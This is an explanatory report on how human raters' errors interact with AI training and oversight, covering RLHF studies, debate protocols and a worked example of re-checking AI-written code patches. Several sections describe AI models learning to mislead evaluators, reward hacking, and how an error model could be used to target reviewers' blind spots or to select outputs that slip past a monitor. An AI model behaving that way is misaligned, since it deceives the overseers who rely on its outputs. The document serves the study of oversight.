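A model of raters' errors that fits today's reviews well can fail once developers train the AI on those raters' verdicts. RLHF makes the outputs that raters approve more common, including those they approve by mistake. It also makes the AI's mistakes that raters catch rarer, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes are ones that raters miss.

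### How approval changes the mix of outputs

Suppose an AI produces three kinds of output, and a round of training makes each kind more or less common in proportion to how often raters approve it.

| Kind of output | Raters approve | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 95% | 70% | 87% |
| Obviously wrong | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| Wrong but convincing | 80% | 10% | 10% |

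Training has reduced wrong outputs from 30% of the total to 13%. The raters judge exactly as they did before, but they now approve 66% of the wrong outputs, up from 33%, because most of the remaining mistakes are convincing.

An error model that had learned only the average would still predict 33%. A model that distinguished obvious mistakes from convincing ones would stay accurate as long as training changed only how common each kind was. It would fail if training produced a new kind of mistake, because it would have no data on how raters respond to it.

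The improvement also depends on the AI being able to find right answers. On questions it can't answer, training can only replace obvious mistakes with convincing ones. If the two kinds of mistake start in the same proportions as in the table, mistaken approvals rise from 33% to 66% of all outputs.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that when AI agents trained on human judgement do alignment research, their remaining errors will be concentrated among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect some errors that human researchers would rarely make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. An error model fitted to reviews of human work would have little data on such errors. They argue from theory and don't say how quickly the shift would happen.

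### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave an early demonstration with real evaluators. They compared small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks with gold labels. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question from QuALITY, the test about long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem from APPS.

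For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward after a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators.

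Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
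|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but false approvals rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS. Wen and colleagues calculated false approvals only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. In the first row of the table, evaluators were wrong more often after training than if they had guessed at random.

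Carelessness is unlikely to explain the increase in errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, although the programming result comes from only ten people.

RLHF changed the outputs in ways that undermined the evaluators' usual checks. Before RLHF, the model might begin a wrong answer by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Evaluators of programs often looked first for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of them. Its faulty programs were also harder to read and could pass all of an evaluator's own tests. A model of evaluator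 error that treated a passed test as a sign of a safe approval would therefore have become less accurate after RLHF.

### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues described their method as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. On QuALITY, the reward models never saw the story, so they couldn't check answers against it, and the model being trained saw only the beginning. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not. When a model can't find the right answer and wouldn't be rewarded for finding it, it can raise its score only by arguing more persuasively.

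Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of stagnating. When they hid most of the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance.

Chandna and colleagues say that "reward hacking" disappeared even in that last result, because they define it as a rising score with falling accuracy. But a rising score with flat accuracy is close to what Wen and colleagues reported. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two setups. Their model gave fewer wrong answers, but nobody measured whether people found the remaining ones more convincing, as in the table of three kinds of output.

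In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long document for every answer. They also say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they never explicitly rewarded deceiving humans. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

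The critique is persuasive about ordinary RLHF on QuALITY, where a competent developer would give the model the story. The experiment is still informative about cases where the reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones. AISI's version of the problem is partly such a case, but its model is better informed than its raters, whereas Wen and colleagues' model usually couldn't find the truth either. The critique applies less to the programming result, because the software cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions and the reward resembled what evaluators actually did.

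Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate evidence. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a large increase, while all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked became more common on one benchmark. These results show that the writing changed, but not how many false statements the evaluators believed.

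### What studies of persuasion add

Current models are far more persuasive than the small ones in that experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems and people could change others' views on British policy. AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by about 21p, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

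AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell when a speaker was making things up, since their sense of this had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were false.

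These participants were discussing political questions, most of which have no gold label, with an AI instructed to persuade them. They weren't reviewing its output, and nobody paid them to find mistakes, so the results don't show how often a reviewer with documents and tests would approve a wrong answer. They do suggest that an error model should include the number of claims in an output, because a reviewer with ten minutes can check a larger share of 12 claims than of 37.

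The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. That is less reassuring for oversight, because a rater's verdict is added to the training data or used to approve the work for release long before the effect wears off.

### Students that learn their supervisor's mistakes

Researchers can't yet test how people would supervise an AI far more capable than themselves, so in 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a substitute. They trained a weak model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels. They also had the correct labels, so they could see whether the stronger model (the student) copied the mistakes of the weak one (the supervisor). The student often did better than its supervisor, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student would score 90% when trained on correct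 labels, a student that scores 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered half the gap.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to explain how this can happen. In the model, a student inherits only the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent. In two example cases, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 6 when it can learn the larger part of the supervisors' error and 3 when it can't.

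This suggests that when people do the judging, a wrong click does little lasting harm, because nothing in the answer distinguishes it from a right click and so the AI has no pattern to copy. A preference for confident answers does give the AI a pattern, since a language model can easily recognise confidence. The errors that are easiest to predict from the output are therefore also among the easiest for the AI to learn. Errors that depend only on the overseer or the working conditions, such as those caused by a bad night's sleep, can be predictable without being learnable like this, because the AI has no information about their cause.

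Li and Cai also prove that a developer can't always tell from unlabelled data whether the student has filtered out the errors or learned them. In one example, two situations produce identical observations but require opposite decisions about which supervisor to trust. The developer needs some gold labels to tell the two apart.

The favourable result can also reverse when the data change. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple weak-to-strong training then often leaves the strong model worse than its supervisors. Learning how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors improved results on unfamiliar data by more than 30%. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that when both the original training data and the weak labels are biased, mixing them generally doesn't lead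 to the right answer, however much data there is.

### Whether predictable errors cost a little or a lot

People who accept these findings still disagree about how much damage raters' mistakes will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argues that an AI trained on human ratings will learn to predict raters' regular mistakes, and that a powerful AI maximising those ratings would be lethal. Others point out that neural networks tolerate bad labels surprisingly well. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits when wrong labels outnumber right ones by twenty to one, provided the right label is more common than any single wrong one.

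That condition matters, because accuracy fell to about 50% when experimenters made one particular wrong label as common as the right one. When most raters make the same mistake on an item, the wrong label is the most common one, so a network that learns the labels well will give the wrong answer.

The OpenAI experiments support both sides to some extent. Students with a larger advantage over their supervisor repeated fewer of its mistakes, but students copied mistakes heavily when the mistakes were easy to predict. It's also hard to say how many shared mistakes are copies. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of questions, and the student agrees with 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The student is then wrong on 34% of questions, including 28% where it shares the supervisor's mistake. But if the student would have missed half of the questions the supervisor got wrong even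 if it had been trained on gold labels, because those questions were hard, copying accounts for only 8 of those 28 percentage points.

The errors also depend on how hard the developer pushes for high ratings. Suppose one output in 1,000 is wrong but so appealing that raters score it above everything else. A developer who picks one output at random will get such an output 0.1% of the time. One who generates 100 and keeps the highest-rated will get one about 10% of the time, and one who generates 1,000 will get one 63% of the time. A flaw that hardly affects raters' average accuracy can therefore make a search return a wrong output most of the time.

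Developers limit this by penalising the model for moving far from its starting point. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, relaxing the penalty kept raising the reward model's score, while people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. Stopping near the peak avoids the worst of the decline. But OpenAI found the peak by asking people which summaries they preferred, which can't reveal mistakes those people miss.

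### Debate with some human answers overturned

In AI safety, debate means training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The hope is that pointing out a lie will be easier than defending one, so that honest answers win. If the argument is too long for the judge to follow, the debaters narrow it to a single disputed step, and the judge decides only that step. People in Carro and colleagues' experiment judged somewhat better after reading opposing arguments. But the UK AI Security Institute doesn't expect existing forms of debate to produce reliable honesty, because honesty can be much harder than deception in what it calls "obfuscated arguments". Debate also relies on people to judge the disputed steps, and they may get those wrong systematically.

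Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to tolerate such errors without knowing where they are. It assumes only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions:

P(human answer to x is wrong) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ

The distribution μ specifies how often each question comes up. This assumption limits how many answers are wrong but, unlike an error model, doesn't specify which ones. Irving expects developers to deal separately with errors when they know where they occur.

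In his protocol, one debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may pick questions making up at most ε of the distribution and change the human answers to them however he likes. If Alice's case for a false statement depends on human mistakes, Bob can use these changes to correct them. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of changes.

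Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overturn 100 answers. If any one of 150 separate answers would prove Alice's case, Bob can't overturn them all. But if her case depends on one human answer, Bob overturns it and she loses, even if the answer was right. The protocol therefore rejects some true statements. The institute says it aims to report uncertainty when changing an ε-fraction of answers could flip the result.

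Bob can't write down a ruling on every possible question in advance, so Irving suggests saving a copy of him, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever a human answer matters, Cliff decides whether to reject it, and is then reset so that he can't adapt to the debate. Testing Cliff on questions sampled from μ shows whether he rejects more than his allowance. Irving acknowledges that Cliff would have to work out a great deal beforehand, which could be very hard.

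### Natural questions and the debaters' questions

The value of ε means little without a specified distribution μ. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters end up asking people.

If people are wrong on 1% of natural questions, a debater who benefits from their mistakes has a reason to steer towards that 1%. If 60% of the questions in debates come from that 1%, people will be wrong on 60% of the questions they are asked, although their error rate on natural questions is still 1%. RLHF causes the same shift in ordinary outputs, and a low error rate measured before training doesn't rule it out.

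Developers can observe the induced questions by running the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural distribution at all. But to measure people's error rate on the induced questions, they need gold labels for them. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, they would need to check about 300 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes. If they retrain the debaters in response, the questions may change again, and they would need to start over.

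A later paper that Irving wrote with Bowkis and colleagues describes two more difficulties. Some of the small questions will still require judgements that experts disagree about, such as how relevant an experiment is to a model's safety. The answers may also rest on the same assumptions, so that several are wrong together, and existing debate methods don't combine such answers well.

### Objections to ε

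In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how to choose ε when many of the important questions have no known answers to compare with people's. Irving replied that developers can sometimes estimate the error rate by getting better answers from a larger team with more expertise and time, although they also need to know μ. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly.

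Irving admits that the second method "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε that still allows useful work, which may be smaller than people's true error rate. If that ε is 2% and people are wrong on 5% of questions, the protocol will run but its guarantee won't apply.

Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's changes. He compared the human to an oracle that can tell whether any computer program eventually stops. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's possible answers, so Bob could change them all. All the human judgements relevant to a specialised scientific question might likewise fit within Bob's allowance. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply didn't address it.

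Roger Dearnaley objected that the assumption is too simple, because errors depend on the person's skills and condition as well as the task, and manipulation can push the errors in a chosen direction. He wanted researchers to model how errors depend on these factors and compensate for them. Such a model could reduce ε by predicting where some of the previously unknown errors occur, but only if it stayed accurate on the questions that trained debaters ask.

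### Using an error model against the people it describes

A developer can improve oversight by using a model to predict which outputs a reviewer will wrongly approve, then sending those outputs to a second reviewer. Someone who wants to deceive the first reviewer can use the same model to search for such outputs and select them. The more detailed the model is, the more precisely they can target a particular reviewer's gaps in knowledge or the hour when that reviewer is most tired.

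*Can we trust the judge* proposes training debaters with knowledge of human judges' cognitive biases, so that one debater learns to find flaws in the other's answers that a judge might miss. That could expose mistakes before a person has to rule on them. But a debater trained with the same information and rewarded for winning could learn which flaws it can leave in its own arguments without the judge noticing.

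If an AI's reward depends on passing both a reviewer and an error model that flags suspicious approvals, training will favour outputs that get past both, whether or not the developer intends this. Keeping the error model out of the reward removes that direct pressure, but a developer who repeatedly discards versions of the AI that the error model flags still selects for versions it doesn't flag.

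## Using error predictions to decide what to re-check

A developer who keeps an error model out of training can still use it to decide which finished reviews to re-check. Suppose reviewers at a software company approve or reject 10,000 AI-written patches a month. Some of their verdicts are wrong, and the company can't review every patch twice. To predict which verdicts are wrong, it first needs a set of verdicts it already knows to be right or wrong.

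### Where the gold labels come from

The company can plant faults in sound patches and see which of the faulty patches its reviewers approve. This takes little work, because whoever plants a fault knows the right verdict. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies run a similar test, counting how many planted flaws get past both AI monitors and human reviewers.

The drawback is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may have the same trouble, since a missing safety check leaves nothing to look at. A company that tests its reviewers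 only with inserted mistakes won't find out how often they miss omissions.

The size of the planted errors matters too. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points out and 55% of those that were four points out. The benchmark in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) covers three levels of severity and includes a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms, though the paper warns that its mix of errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally. Some planted errors turn out not to be errors. *Tampered ML* (2026) altered published experiment designs, then asked human reviewers whether each planted flaw was real and consequential.

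Another source is work that experts have annotated in detail. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with a smaller set on law. Most of the flawed solutions come with an expert's note on where or what the error is, so a tester can tell whether an overseer who rejected a solution had found the real fault or was lucky.

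The medical dataset shows how hard such labels are to get. It began with 319 exam questions, most of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly. Clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet individual clinicians matched the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. Recchia and colleagues discarded 97 questions on which neither of two clinicians had matched the official answer. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it may also remove questions on which doctors make the same mistake.

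Later events can also supply gold labels. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies record the defects that turn up in AI-generated work, how long each took to find, and whether a person had reviewed the work. These are real defects in their natural proportions, but the records leave out any that nobody finds. They also leave out false rejections, because a patch that a reviewer wrongly rejects never runs.

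If the company can state exactly what a patch should do, a computer can check a formal proof that the patch does it. The proof can cover inputs that no reviewer thought of testing. But it doesn't show that the specification matches what the customer wanted, and nobody can write such an exact specification for tact or clarity.

### New patches, new reviewers and a new AI model

The company should test its predictor on patches that weren't used to fit it, and it should keep related patches, such as those from the same project, together when it divides the data. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) predicted when doctors would disagree about a photograph of a patient's eye. They put all of a patient's photographs on the same side of the split, so that a network couldn't score well by recognising a patient from its training data.

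Passing this test doesn't show that the predictor will work for new reviewers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes an error model of a common form:

log-odds of an error = effect of the item's features + the annotator's own tendency + residual variation

The model estimates the annotator's tendency, a single number, from that person's past labels. Suppose the company fits such a model to two reviewers who do equal amounts of work and misjudge 2% and 18% of patches. From the reviewer's identity alone, the model can rank their new verdicts quite well by how likely they are to be wrong. But it has no estimate for a reviewer who joins next month, so it must treat that person as average. To measure how well the model works for newcomers, the company has to fit it without any verdicts from some of the reviewers, then test it on those verdicts.

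An error model can also become outdated even when the pool of reviewers stays the same. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the accuracy of unaided raters from the same pool rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. A model fitted to the first round would have overestimated their errors in the last.

A new AI model can change what an item's features indicate. If the old model wrote sparse comments mainly when its code was faulty, sparse comments helped identify faulty code. If the new model comments everything thoroughly, its faulty code no longer carries that warning. Training an AI model on reviewers' verdicts also tends to leave in the mistakes that reviewers miss. The right test is to fit the predictor to reviews of one AI model's work and score it on reviews of its successor's.

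### What a moderately accurate predictor is worth

Suppose the company's reviewers misjudge 5% of patches, or 500 out of 10,000. Suppose its predictor correctly classifies 67.7% of the wrong verdicts and 67.7% of the right ones, matching the overall accuracy of the board-only chess network. The predictor then flags about 339 of the 500 wrong verdicts and about 3,068 of the 9,500 right ones. In total, it flags about 3,407 verdicts, or 34%, and only 10% of those are real errors.

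This sounds poor, but it is twice as good as choosing at random.

| Verdicts re-checked | Number | Errors among them | Re-checks per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 3,407 | 170 | 20 |
| All flagged | 3,407 | 339 | 10 |
| Riskiest 5% | 500 | about 104 | about 5 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |

For the third row, we assume that the predictor gives each verdict a risk score, and that the scores of right and wrong verdicts form two equally wide bell curves. A company with a small budget does better to re-check the few hundred verdicts with the highest risk scores than to choose flagged verdicts at random.

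Which verdicts to re-check depends on how much an uncaught error costs. If re-checking corrects every error, re-checking all the flagged verdicts is worthwhile when an error costs more than about 10 re-checks. The unflagged verdicts still contain about 161 errors, or about one in 41, so re-checking them is worthwhile only when an error costs more than about 41 re-checks. Between these limits, the company should re-check only the flagged verdicts. For a flaw that could expose customers' passwords, it should probably re-check everything and use the predictor only to decide the order.

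The company also has to pay for the predictor. Finding 339 errors at random would take about 6,770 re-checks, so the predictor saves about 3,360 re-checks for every 10,000 patches. Van Calster and colleagues suggest having at least 200 known errors for a precise calibration curve, which would take about 4,000 gold labels at a 5% error rate. If a gold label costs as much as a re-check, the savings cover this after about 12,000 patches. If it costs ten times as much, they take about 119,000 patches, or a year's work, and the company may have switched to another AI model by then. Planting faults in patches lowers the cost, but the predictor might learn to spot faults that differ from real ones.

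If a better AI model reduces the share of misjudged patches to 2%, and the predictor stays equally accurate on right and wrong verdicts, it will still flag 33% of verdicts. Only 4% of those flags will be real errors, and finding each one will take 24 re-checks instead of 10. In principle, the company could notice the change from the number of flags alone, using a correction that appears in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026):

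error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (share of errors flagged − false-flag rate)

With 34.07% of verdicts flagged, the estimated error rate is (34.07 − 32.3) / (67.7 − 32.3), or 5%. But if the true false-flag rate were 30% instead of 32.3%, the same number of flags would imply an error rate of nearly 11%. This predictor is too weak for the correction to replace fresh gold labels.

### Responding to a flag

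Asking a second reviewer to re-check the flagged patches won't reduce the number of errors if that reviewer is also wrong on 10% of them and the second verdict simply replaces the first. The company will still have about 339 errors, because the second reviewer will make about as many new mistakes as they correct.

A second opinion becomes useful when the company investigates disagreements. If the two reviewers err independently and at the same rate on every flagged patch, they will disagree on about 610 of the 3,407 patches. An expert who settled all 610 correctly would fix 305 of the 339 errors.

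None of this works if the second reviewer has the same blind spot as the first. If neither knows that a certain encryption setting is unsafe, they will both approve every patch that uses it. They won't disagree about those patches, so the expert will never see them. If this blind spot accounts for all the errors, the company will have paid for 3,407 extra reviews and fixed nothing. If it accounts for four fifths of them, the second reviewer can reveal at most 68 errors, or about one for every 50 extra reviews.

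*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites evidence of the same problem in panels of AI judges. In both cases, the second judge should have different knowledge from the first, even if the second is no more accurate overall.

A more expert reviewer may have fewer blind spots, but the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* sometimes got the answer wrong even with half an hour. In a later version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues (2026) compared the best AI model with a single clinician at telling sound medical solutions from flawed ones, using only the questions they considered reliable. The model had an F1 of 0.94 and the clinician 0.55. On the Lojban dataset, the human expert did about as well as the best model. Whether a flagged answer should go to an expert or an AI therefore depends on the subject.

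More time should help a reviewer who was rushed or forgot a step, but do little for one who lacks the necessary knowledge. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that people's accuracy did not consistently rise when AI assistance made them take much longer.

The assistance could also make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues had groups of three people judge items such as deceptive conversations and unsafe plans. On the items that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups that saw up to three AI-suggested answers were right 20.6% of the time. Overall accuracy was similar (62.5% unaided and 61.7% with suggestions) because the groups with suggestions did better where Sonnet was right. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the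 assistance. The result fits Jain and colleagues' finding that evidence is safer to show without a verdict.

Spotting a problem helps only if the reviewer acts on it. In *EduPanel*, experts revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI's rating contained a planted error, compared with 17% where it was correct.

Running more tests or checking a proof avoids human blind spots if someone has specified the requirement in advance. This is usually the best first response to a flagged patch, because a computer can check every flagged patch at little cost.

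When the verdicts are training labels, the developer can discard the flagged ones. In the worked example, this would reduce the share of wrong labels from 5% to 2.4%, but it would also throw out 3,068 right ones. Those may be especially useful for training, since the flagged items are likely to be the difficult ones that the AI most needs to learn from.

A developer can cancel a judgement before anyone makes it. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) predicted which annotators would disagree with the majority about images from two public datasets. The main predictors were the image's ambiguity, the annotator's skill and the annotator's fatigue within a shift. In simulations on real annotation records, cancelling the assignments most likely to produce disagreement removed 35% of the repeated work and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority labels, as long as the predictor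 was regularly recalibrated. This saves money when the majority is right, but if most annotators share a mistake, the method may cancel the work of an annotator who would have noticed it.

### Predicting when doctors will disagree

Raghu and colleagues' work on eye photographs offers some of the best evidence that a model can predict expert disagreement from the item alone. Doctors grade the photographs from 1 to 5 for damage to the retina from diabetes. The researchers trained a network to predict directly whether doctors would disagree about a photograph. It had an AUC of 0.78, slightly better than the 0.77 they got by training a network to diagnose the disease and measuring how uncertain its diagnosis was.

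The researchers also tested whether the network could predict error, using a separate set of photographs that several specialists had graded individually. For each photograph, three doctors had discussed the case and agreed on a diagnosis. The network predicted, with an AUC of 0.81, whether the majority of individual grades would differ from this consensus. It was also about as good as a sample of five doctors' grades at ranking the photographs by how far the individual grades were likely to be from the consensus. To the extent that the consensus was right, a network trained only on disagreement could therefore also predict some error.

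In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), much the same group used such predictions to divide work between doctors and a diagnostic algorithm. They gave the algorithm the photographs where the doctors' predicted chance of error exceeded the algorithm's by the most, and used the doctors' freed time for extra opinions on the rest. The error rate was about 5.5% for doctors alone, 4% for the algorithm alone, and about 3.5% for the best division of work.

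Doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on only about 5% of the photographs, so the task was mostly to identify those few. Dividing the cases by actual error rates instead of predicted ones gave much better results. Raghu and colleagues suggest that improving the error predictions might reduce errors more than further small improvements to the diagnostic algorithm.

### Routing between people and language models

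Systems that "learn to defer" decide which cases to pass to a person. Three recent experiments applied this idea to judgment tasks relevant to AI oversight, mainly by using the AI's confidence to decide whose answer to accept. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes the second experiment.

| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | Routed | Perfect routing |
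|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | no average gain | 78.0% |

Perfect routing means choosing the right answer whenever either the people or the AI had it.

Jain and colleagues' routing worked because people were about 11 points more accurate than the AI on the 280 low-confidence sentences. These sentences made up 15% of the total, so sending them to people raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. Giving the people search results and quoted evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they report results on, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

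Xu and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks and gained only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. On tasks that involved spotting deception, where an overseer would most want help, the AI's confidence did not help identify wrong answers (AUC of about 0.50).

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the people and the AI. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73, which would be respectable for an error model, but routing also requires predicting whether the people will do any better.

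Choosing which items to send to people is hard. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. On the other 72%, the router's choice of answer didn't affect accuracy. A router that sent people 60% of the items they would correct and 50% of those they would spoil would gain 7.6 percentage points of accuracy and lose 7.8. Difficult items tend to fall into both groups, so sending people the items that are difficult for the AI isn't enough.

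People's errors correlated less with those of either AI model (about 0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60), so a person can be a better second judge for an AI than another AI of similar accuracy. However, Xu and colleagues used only one AI model, and Shi and colleagues fitted separate routing rules for each of their models, so neither experiment shows whether a router keeps working after the AI model is upgraded.

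A company can also make its router look better than it is by treating people's answers as the truth, because every case the router sends to a person then counts as correct. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling products in online retail that sends doubtful cases to people and treats their answers this way, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

With confidence-based routing, people also never see the answers on which the AI is confidently wrong. The software company's predictor similarly misses errors in the verdicts it doesn't flag. If the predictor is working as expected, re-checking 300 random unflagged verdicts each month should turn up about seven errors. If it turns up 20, the predictor has probably stopped working, and the company can use those 20 new examples to start repairing it.
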